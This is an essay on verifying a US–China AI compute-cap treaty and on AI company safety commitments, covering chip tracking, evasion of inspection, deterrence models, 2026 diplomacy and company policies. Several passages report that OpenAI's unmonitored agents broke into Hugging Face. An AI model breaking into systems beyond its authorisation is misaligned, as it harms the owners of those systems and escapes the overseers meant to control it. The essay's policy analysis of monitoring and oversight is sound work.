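Suppose the United States and China agreed to declare every large training run and to let each other monitor it. In a training run, chips process an enormous body of data and gradually adjust the billions of numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. The agreement would set a threshold for compute, the amount of computing power a run uses, and any run above it that a country hadn't declared in advance would be a violation.

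*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses this agreement as a test case. The agreement wouldn't stop either country from building more capable models, but each would get warning of what the other was doing. Both might want that if neither expected a small lead to last. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would have much less reason to sign.

### Why a large run is visible

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements (a GPU is the kind of chip used to train most AI models). Four of them cap the size of a training run, at limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would take about a month to perform 10²⁵ operations, and 100,000 chips would take nearly ten months to perform 10²⁷.

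A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would be hard to hide because it draws about 100 megawatts, roughly as much as 90,000 American homes, and needs a large cooling plant. Inspectors could also start counting chips at a handful of factories. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them.

### The proposed checks

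Two studies set out how such an agreement might work against a government willing to spend billions on cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how soon each check could be ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks: confirming that declared runs happened as described, that they followed the rules, that known data centres did no other large runs, and that there are no hidden data centres. It proposes six layers of checks, three technical and three based on people, and each layer is meant to cover all four tasks on its own.

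Monitoring would start with a register of AI chips, listing who owns them and where they are. Inspectors could then check a random sample. If 1 percent of the listed chips were missing, a sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time. But this wouldn't detect chips that a country never listed. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and could probably trace many of the rest. New chips are easier to trace, because inspectors can follow them from the factory. Inspectors could eventually also verify a chip's rough location by timing its replies to signals from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means that the chip is nearby.

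Satellite images can already show the construction and cooling equipment of a large data centre without the other country's permission, but they can't show whether it houses AI chips or what the chips are doing. Electricity records can reveal a large, steady load, but factories and cryptocurrency mines produce those too. Both methods are mainly useful for deciding where to send inspectors.

Inspectors could visit declared sites, count chips and install cameras fairly soon if both governments agreed. Scher and Thiergart say such access can often replace technology that isn't ready, though it exposes more secrets. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that international organisations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. For AI,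 they recommend continuous monitoring, with inspections to follow up anything unusual. They would let the data trigger inspections automatically because governments hesitate to accuse one another, as the unused challenge inspections for chemical weapons suggest. Finding inspectors could be difficult because international weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 or more.

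The hardest task is to find out what the chips in a known data centre have been doing. In "compute accounting", the operator logs every job, and inspectors check whether the jobs explain all the time the chips were running. Using the figures above, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours, or about a month on all the chips in a 10,000-chip centre. If the operator can account for 95 percent of that time, the remainder is only enough for a twentieth of the run. Unexplained time at twenty such centres could add up to a full run, so inspectors would need to total it across the country.

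The operator could falsify its logs, so inspectors would repeat randomly chosen pieces of the work on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which operators commit to their records before inspectors choose what to check, so they can't tailor the records to that choice. Security features inside the chips could also produce records, but Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough, since individual researchers with small budgets have defeated such features in leading companies' products. They suggest instead attaching separate devices that measure each chip's power use or copy a sample of the data passing between chips.

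A simpler option is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Chips that train a model together must constantly share much more data than chips that answer users' written questions. Scher and Thiergart think modified versions of existing network equipment could enforce such a limit without inspectors seeing any code. But the limit would also hamper some permitted work, such as generating video.

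Checks that rely on people are the most ready to use. Baker and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers and regular interviews with staff, alongside ordinary intelligence work. Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 300 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 95 percent chance of at least one report. But a government can choose loyal staff and watch them closely. The secret Soviet weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and ran for 14 years under the treaty before its first important defector. AI projects may also need fewer staff as AI automates more of the work.

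Scher and Thiergart supply the times in this table, except in the last row.

| Check | Usable now? | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Yes, if governments cooperate | Under 1 year |
| Chip counts at declared sites | Yes, if inspectors have access | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | Yes | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves data centres | Mostly | Under 2 years |
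| Monitoring devices added to existing chips | No | 1–3 years |
| Chips that report their location | No | 2–4 years |
| New chips with secure monitoring built in | No | 2–5 years |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Largely | Short notice, no figure given |

The longer estimates count from when a serious effort begins. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* similarly concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they worked hard at it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the hardware methods as feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". An agreement signed now would therefore have to rely on inspectors, satellites and informants.

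### Where the checks are weak

Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden sites the weakest point. Outsiders can find most very large data centres, but the visible signs become weaker as sites get smaller, and deliberate concealment makes detection harder at any size. They base this on public research, so intelligence agencies may do better. The problem should shrink over time if every new chip goes to a monitored site, because a hidden stock that can't grow will become outdated.

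Developers can also divide a training run among several sites. Google has already trained models across multiple data centres, and researchers keep reducing the amount of data that the sites need to exchange. Watching only the largest buildings would therefore miss some large runs. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of buildings.

Better algorithms make the threshold less effective. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about three every year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations to reach today would take about 4 × 10²³ in three years. The two governments would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same capability, and each reduction would bring in more sites and companies. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could hold back a given capability forever,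 and they see verification as a way to gain time to prepare defences before the capability spreads.

A developer can improve an existing model's answers without a new training run by letting it compute for longer on each question, and a training threshold wouldn't cover this. Daley therefore treats a large training run as a useful warning sign rather than a measure of what a country's AI can do. Monitoring how countries use their models would be much harder, because inspectors would need to know about every copy.

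### Between missile silos and biotechnology

AI shares features with both extremes of the earlier comparison. A large data centre is a fixed installation that satellites can see, like a missile silo, but it can do civilian and military work with the same equipment, like a biotechnology laboratory. The same chips might train a medical model one month and a cyberweapon the next.

The reference agreement avoids part of this problem because it counts compute regardless of purpose. An inspector who finds an undeclared run above the threshold has therefore found a violation, while one who finds anthrax in a laboratory may not have. But the inspector would still have to work in a building that may also serve companies, spies and the armed forces.

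Information about how chips are used could reveal how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory organises its work. This is the transparency–security trade-off again, and Daley argues that AI makes it worse because the problems feed one another:

1. A government fears what its rival could infer from monitoring data, so it restricts the data.
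2. With less data, the rival is less certain that the government is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks reveal more, which strengthens the original fear.

Better analysis doesn't necessarily break this cycle. Software that can find a banned run in a mass of records can also find secrets in them, and a rival can store the records until it has better software. A government has to consider what its data might reveal years later, so more powerful monitoring could leave fewer terms that both sides would accept.

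Daley's historical example is the 1963 nuclear test ban talks, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, rather than the science of detecting explosions. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

A more optimistic article in Lawfare, an American national-security publication, describes cryptographic methods that let one country run an agreed test on its private data and prove the result to another without showing the data. If these methods worked well enough, they would remove much of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Daley also wants monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else, but doubts that the separation can be complete. Researchers have reduced leaks in six limited tasks,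 but not in a whole system under attack by a foreign state, and a rival can always combine a harmless-looking result with its other intelligence. Daley's cycle is a plausible danger, though the case for it so far rests on reasoning and precedents from other weapons. It suggests that reducing what the checks reveal may help an agreement more than making them better at detecting cheating.

### Would China cheat?

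In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Dodge and Hochberg argue that Beijing wants limits on AI because it "intends to cheat". They say American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that its own side ignored it. China is also behind in the best models and chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. Their evidence includes China's record on trade agreements, violations by Germany after the First World War and by the Soviet Union, and the diversion of restricted American chips. In 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers containing such chips.

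This evidence shows less about China's intentions than is claimed. It includes no case of China breaking an arms control treaty, although the State Department has raised concerns about its military work on toxins. Diverting the chips broke American export rules, which China never agreed to follow. The diversion does show that governments currently track chips far too loosely for the reference agreement. Being behind could also give China a reason to comply, because the trailing country gains more from warnings about its rival's progress.

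Dodge and Hochberg also consider verification nearly impossible, because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. This is a strong objection to rules about how people use AI, but a weaker one to a rule about large training runs. Suspicion of China is a reason to insist on good checks, as suspicion of the Soviet Union was during the Cold War.

Nuclear arms control gives some reason to think cheating on an AI agreement could be detected. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure in the strongest monitoring systems, which caught the few serious violations that came to light. However, the record can't include violations that nobody discovered, and weaker, earlier systems repeatedly missed undeclared nuclear sites. The strongest systems also took decades to build, and governments strengthened nuclear inspections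 partly because Iraq had come close to a bomb despite the earlier ones.

The sceptics are more persuasive about what happens after cheating is detected. Other governments knew that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles and did little about it, and the United States took years to respond effectively to Russia's banned missile. Governments would probably have less time to hesitate under an AI agreement.

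### Detection in time

Detecting a violation is useful only if the other side can respond before the cheating country has secured its advantage. For a pause in AI development, Gan's condition is that the time needed to detect a secret advance and respond to it must be shorter than the time the cheating country needs to catch up. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months a year later and 5.7 months after two years, because its stock of chips keeps growing while the leader's models don't improve. If detection and response took ten months in total, they would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

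Cost also limits how reliable the checks can be. In Gan's example, the most monitoring either country would pay for gives about a 49 percent chance of discovering a secret advance within 12 months. The payoffs are invented, so the exact figure means little.

The reference agreement is easier to enforce in one respect, because both countries keep developing AI and a secret training run gains less ground than it would against a rival that had stopped. But the time for a warning may be shorter. Frontier training runs usually last a few months, and a developer can copy the finished model far more quickly. Daley points out that discovering the run after that tells the other side what happened but comes too late to serve as a warning. Both countries would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate quickly and on penalties, such as extra inspections or the loss of market access.

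The checks differ in how early they could expose cheating. Satellite images could reveal a large new site before its chips start work. Frequent counts could reveal missing chips before or during a run. Inspectors who examine logs months later would usually discover cheating too late. An informant might come forward in the first week or after many years. Continuous records from the chips would be the most likely to expose a secret run inside a known data centre before it finished, but the technology to make those records trustworthy is still years away.

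## How changes in relative strength would strain an AI agreement

The ABM and INF treaties each lasted about 30 years, and by the end the balance of power behind them had changed. The balance behind an AI agreement would probably change much sooner, because the technology changes within months. A leader that expects to stay ahead, a follower that expects to catch up and a newcomer outside the agreement would each strain the agreement in a different way.

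### The balance in late 2026

Finke's analysis of how an AI agreement should end uses an estimate that American AI models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The gap in hardware is much wider. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips, and projects 141,000 by early 2028. In a November 2026 report, Epoch AI put the site at about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

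China's own chip production will not close this gap soon. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work at full speed, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Combining the two, Nvidia's lead in total computing power produced would shrink from roughly 200-fold to roughly 100-fold.

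China can also buy American chips, so the balance depends partly on American policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028 or 2029. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China has so far ordered few of them (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In mid-November the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions further, including on Chinese customers who rent computing power abroad.

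The whole field is speeding up. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. In November, the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. That estimate covers only one company, but it makes a self-reinforcing lead more plausible.

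The two countries also judge their relative strength differently. Bessent thinks China's chip industry is "probably many years behind". Chinese state media and commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) say Washington asked for AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the advantage. If both governments expect to win a race, each may demand more than the other will give, as happened with battleships.

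### Why terms go out of date

Suppose two countries, A and B, agree on terms that suit their relative strength, and the terms stop fitting once B has doubled its strength relative to A. If A's navy grows by 5 percent a year and B's by 10 percent, that doubling takes about 15 years. If A's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and B's 3.5-fold, it takes about two. If revising the terms took a year, negotiators in the computing case would spend about half their time on revisions.

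Better algorithms also weaken a cap on training compute. At the threefold yearly gain mentioned earlier, a training run at the cap would achieve after five years what initially required 243 times as much compute.

Such a cap would disadvantage the United States more than China from the start. If each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, as assumed earlier, the Inner Mongolian site could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in under four days and one of 10²⁷ in about a year. China could therefore reach any of the proposed caps at a single site, while the United States would give up much of the benefit of having more chips.

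### A leader that expects to stay ahead

In the original missile example, an 11 percent chance of detection was enough to deter cheating. Now suppose a leader believes that one secret training run has a probability w of winning it a permanent lead, which would be worth 8 a year instead of the 3 it gets from the agreement.

1. Cheating still gains the leader 2 this year.
2. A permanent lead would add 5 a year from next year onward, which is worth 45 today. The chance of winning it therefore adds 45w.
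3. If the run doesn't win, being caught costs 18, as before. The expected loss is 18p(1 − w), because a country that has won permanently no longer needs the agreement.
4. The leader complies only if 18p(1 − w) is at least 2 + 45w.

| Chance that a secret run wins for good | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 20% | 76% |
| 30% | None is enough |

Even perfect monitoring would not stop the leader from cheating if it believed its chance of success was above about one in four. The leader would cheat even if that belief were wrong.

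The same belief can make the leader give less weight to the agreement's future benefits. If the leader also thinks there is a one in three chance each year that somebody else will win for good, the agreement may not last long anyway. Next year's benefits then count for 0.6 of this year's instead of 0.9, and the loss from being caught falls from 18 to 3. With even a 10 percent chance of winning, the leader would gain at least 6.5 by cheating and could lose at most 2.7.

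A leader this confident might not sign even Daley's agreement to share warnings. Bessent's statements suggest some of this confidence, since he calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. But the lead is only seven months and could still be lost.

### A follower that is catching up

As a follower gets stronger, its payoff without the agreement, N, rises. Suppose N starts at 1 and rises by 0.5 a year. After four years, N is 3, the same as the follower's payoff inside the agreement.

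If the others catch the follower cheating in the first year, it loses 1.5 the next year, then 1, then 0.5, and after that nothing, because it would have been ready to leave anyway. Those losses are worth about 2.5 today, compared with 18 if N had stayed at 1. Deterring the follower now takes a 79 percent chance of detection. A year later, still three years before it would want to leave openly, the follower would lose only about 1.3 if caught, less than the 2 it gains by cheating, so no monitoring could deter it.

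The leader could prevent this by improving the follower's terms every year, so that the follower always gets 2 more than it would on its own. The leader may be willing to do so, because a race against a stronger rival would hurt the leader more too. The better terms could be sales of American chips, and the threat to stop those sales would give the follower something to lose. But each shipment would also make the follower stronger, and the United States could not easily take back chips it had delivered.

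### An outsider at the frontier

If a country outside the agreement reaches the frontier, the members' restraint helps it overtake them. Suppose this lowers C from 3 to 2, while N and T stay the same because a member that races can keep ahead of the newcomer. The required chance of detection then rises from 11 to 33 percent. At a C of 1.5 it is 78 percent, and below 1.4 no amount of monitoring is enough. All the members face this pressure at once, even if none has done anything wrong. China's missiles put similar pressure on the United States under the INF Treaty.

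Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China would sign and would press other states to join. Few companies make advanced chips, which should help the members slow a newcomer. But an agreement between the United States and China alone would leave gaps, because other countries host chips and rent out computing power.

### When both sides fear the technology

Fear of AI itself has the opposite effect, because it lowers N, the value of an unrestrained race. If both governments think a race would probably end in disaster, N might be −3 instead of 1. A government caught cheating then loses 54 instead of 18, so a 4 percent chance of detection is enough to make it comply. Even a leading government that sees a 10 percent chance of winning for good would comply if the chance of detection were 13 percent, down from 40 percent.

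If a secret training run could also go badly wrong for the country that carries it out, cheating becomes less attractive. Once the payoff from cheating while the other side complies (T) falls below the payoff when both comply (C), each side would comply even without monitoring.

An AI agreement works only if both governments fear the technology more than they fear each other. A government that mainly worries about its rival developing the technology first also dislikes an open race, but it sees secret development as protection.

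Finke assumes that governments willing to negotiate limits would take AI as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s, when they accepted inspections they might otherwise have found too intrusive. This assumption is reasonable for studying how an agreement should end, but it isn't evidence that either government feels this way now.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing in May that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, to plan a formal dialogue and an emergency hotline. Bessent hoped the two countries would agree on the main dangers, including AI agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in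 the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. Asked about the recent break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Bessent blamed the company's managers and said the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked.

During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments confirmed the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical statements, though the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the working groups it set up. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

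By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that a human should always be involved in launching a major military operation. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), doesn't mention this agreement, although it quotes Xi as saying that AI must always remain under human control. Neither account describes a way to check what the armed forces do. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The presidents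 are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

None of these steps limits how either country develops AI. They should be fairly easy to keep because they require so little, and a working channel could help the two governments handle an accident. But they are weak evidence that either side would accept a cap. So far, shared fear has led to a hotline but has not outweighed the American wish to stay ahead.

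### How proposed agreements would end

Researchers have gone further than governments. Finke describes a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues to cap training compute until experts agree that methods for controlling superintelligent AI work, strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, and a cautious global AI project operates under international monitoring. Anthony Aguirre proposed in 2023 never building AI above certain levels of capability, which implies an agreement with no end. Daley's reference agreement has no stated exit terms.

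Finke looks for conditions under which the members should raise a compute cap, and grades each on four tests:

| Condition for raising the cap | Reflects the real risk | Easy to verify | Respects sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A member cites extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
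| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety and preparedness have improved | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The grades are Finke's own judgements, but they point to a real difficulty. Progress in safety is the condition that best reflects the risk, but experts would argue about whether it had been met. A simpler test is easier to manipulate. For example, someone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause an incident.

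Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement that imposes the cap immediately. A new organisation would spend the five years drafting the conditions for relaxing it, which would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on the draft, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

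Putting off the conditions makes the agreement easier to sign, since nobody knows today what proof of safety will look like. But the members would probably need to revise a fixed cap well before its five years were up. If the computing power sold each quarter kept doubling every nine months, it would grow about a hundredfold in that time.

Finke acknowledges that the end date creates another problem, because developers who expect the agreement to lapse can use its last years to prepare for a race. Cheating also becomes more tempting near the end. In the original example, with a 50 percent chance of detection, a member complies in the final year only if it sees at least a 22 percent chance that the others will renew permanently. A country that had grown stronger could also refuse an extension, as either side could have done with New START.

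### Testing the four months

Finke derives the notice period from a scenario in which an outsider gets enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts to build a data centre. The fastest planned data centre of about a gigawatt would take 12 months to build, but the fastest frontier data centre completed so far took about four. With four months' notice, members that gave notice at once would be free of the cap by the time the outsider could start training.

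| Notice | Agreements | Growth in quarterly chip sales over that time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Non-Proliferation Treaty, Biological Weapons Convention, New START | 1.3 times |
| 4 months | Finke's proposal | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | ABM Treaty, INF Treaty | 1.6 times |
| 1 year | Kyoto Protocol, Paris Agreement | 2.5 times |
| 2 years | Washington naval limits | 6.3 times |

Four months is short but not unusual. Finke places it at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements, and three of the arms treaties above require less. If METR's estimate is right, though, Anthropic's models now improve as much in four months as they did in about eight months in 2024 and 2025.

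The scenario also assumes that members notice the outsider's construction site immediately. If they noticed it three months late, the outsider could train for three months before members were free to respond. Finke notes that build times may fall as well, especially if the cap is low enough for a smaller data centre to reach it.

Four months' notice may be too short to protect members against a fellow member that leaves. A cap on training runs doesn't stop a member from building data centres before it gives notice. The others could give notice the next day and be free of the cap almost as soon, but if they then needed 12 months to build their own data centres, the first member would have eight months with more computing power than they could match.

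Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could reach the frontier, citing the relative success of the Washington naval treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the ABM and Non-Proliferation treaties. The naval treaty is an odd precedent, because any party could end it without giving a reason, and Japan did. However, the treaty had a long minimum term. An AI agreement could let its members raise the cap together immediately if an outsider appeared, and require much longer notice from a member that wanted to leave alone.

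## Commitments among AI companies

Governments have only begun to talk about limiting AI, but the companies that build frontier models have been making safety promises since 2023. They made some jointly at government events and others individually. These promises are easier to make and to undo than treaties.

### What a company promise lacks

A company's leaders can adopt a safety policy without anyone else's approval and rewrite it whenever they like, whereas a state usually has to ratify a treaty before it is bound and normally has to give notice before it leaves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies, so outsiders can at least see what has changed.

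The law now limits this freedom a little. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any significant change within 30 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But companies can separate their legal duties from their more ambitious promises. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is tied to legal requirements, while a separate document covers practices that may go beyond them. Anthropic also uses separate documents where the law differs from its policy.

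Competition law may restrict agreements between rivals. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who prove they were harmed can claim three times their losses. Companies that agreed to hold back better models would be limiting competition over quality, and good intentions might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding. It did not accept the society's defense that price competition itself would make buildings unsafe.

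European regulators have also punished companies for agreeing to limit technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. An AI safety pact would have a better purpose, but it would also restrict technical progress.

Companies face less legal risk when they share safety research, agree on ways to test models or jointly ask the government for a law. A narrow pact against a proven danger might also survive in court, but its members couldn't be sure of that when they signed.

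### The White House and Seoul promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight promises at the White House. These included having outsiders test new models, protecting the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and helping people recognise AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined later. Most of the promises covered only models more powerful than those already available, and nobody was appointed to check that the companies kept them.

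In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen companies on public evidence that they had kept their commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, with eleven companies scoring zero. Companies have good reasons to keep security details private, so some may have done more than their scores reflect.

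The promises made in Seoul in May 2024 were more demanding. Sixteen companies, later twenty, agreed to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would set the level at which risks became intolerable, and the company would not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. By March 2025, according to METR, twelve companies had published a framework, though xAI's was only a draft. The other eight signatories faced no penalty.

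Publishing was also the easy part. Each company sets its own thresholds, as countries set their own targets under the Paris Agreement's system of pledge and review, and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, describes when the company may lower its own safeguards. The trigger is another frontier developer creating or releasing a system with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. These ratings apply to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm that such a scenario has occurred", it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must also meet three conditions:

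- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It announces the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The third condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom but would still allow a large drop in safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards of 3. OpenAI could lower its own to 4 and remain the more careful company. The first condition might rule this out, but OpenAI would judge that itself and could argue that the rival's release had already made the world more dangerous.

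The clause is also a poor deterrent. In the earlier missile example, each state complies because it fears the other will start building. If OpenAI weakened its safeguards, it might become a faster competitor, but much of the added risk would fall on the public instead of the careless rival.

The title of a paper by Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sums up a broader criticism: *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. OpenAI's leaders have the final say on safeguards and can change the framework itself. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. But according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), it didn't announce a rewrite until August 2026, when it already suspected that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI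 confirmed the rating two weeks later in *Path to Astra*.

Safeguards can be expensive enough to tempt a company to skip them. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI now requires for its most capable training runs adds about 20 percent to the computing they need. A rival that skipped this monitoring could do about a fifth more work on the same chips.

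### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise restraint regardless of what its rivals did. Its original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

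Anthropic attributes this to a collective-action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but wanted to prepare for it. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

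The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. One threshold is AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which the company defines partly as doubling the rate of progress. METR's November estimate suggests that Anthropic is already close to this. At that threshold, the company recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a leading state couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises only ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and risk reports that outsiders review.

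Anthropic has also made some "competitor-contingent" commitments to follow the industry recommendations. They apply when it "can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same". These commitments therefore depend on Anthropic's own confidence in its rivals, which is hard to establish without monitoring.

AI companies might all prefer joint restraint and still race because each doubts that the others will hold back. Suppose a company gets 4 if everyone holds back, 3 if it alone races, 1 if it and at least one other race, and 0 if it holds back while another races. If q is the chance that all the others hold back, restraint is worth 4q and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), so the company should hold back only if q is at least one half. If each rival independently has an 80 percent chance of holding back, q is 51 percent with three rivals but only 41 percent with four.

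Anthropic also lost some trust over the change. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalls employees insisting more than a dozen times that the old policy was binding. Anthropic's argument for the change is reasonable, but other companies now have less reason to believe its next promise.

Companies still hold back on their own for short periods, though they may not be willing to do so for a year. In August, OpenAI paused training for about two weeks and put its largest run on hold. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest model to improve security, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow longer (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

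### A limit on how well models predict text

OpenAI has proposed a way for the companies to slow down together. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, suggested the limits in November. On 30 November chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI laboratories to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

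The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If the probability is one in five, the perplexity is 5, so lower scores mean better prediction. When the probabilities vary, the score is based on their geometric mean, so a model that gives two successive correct words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4. An agreement would bar companies from training models that score below a set threshold.

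A limit based on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because it would also cover progress from better algorithms, which lower perplexity. But Altman and Brockman's proposal so far contains no agreed obligation, and Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

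Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but identifies three drawbacks. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, sets out these drawbacks.

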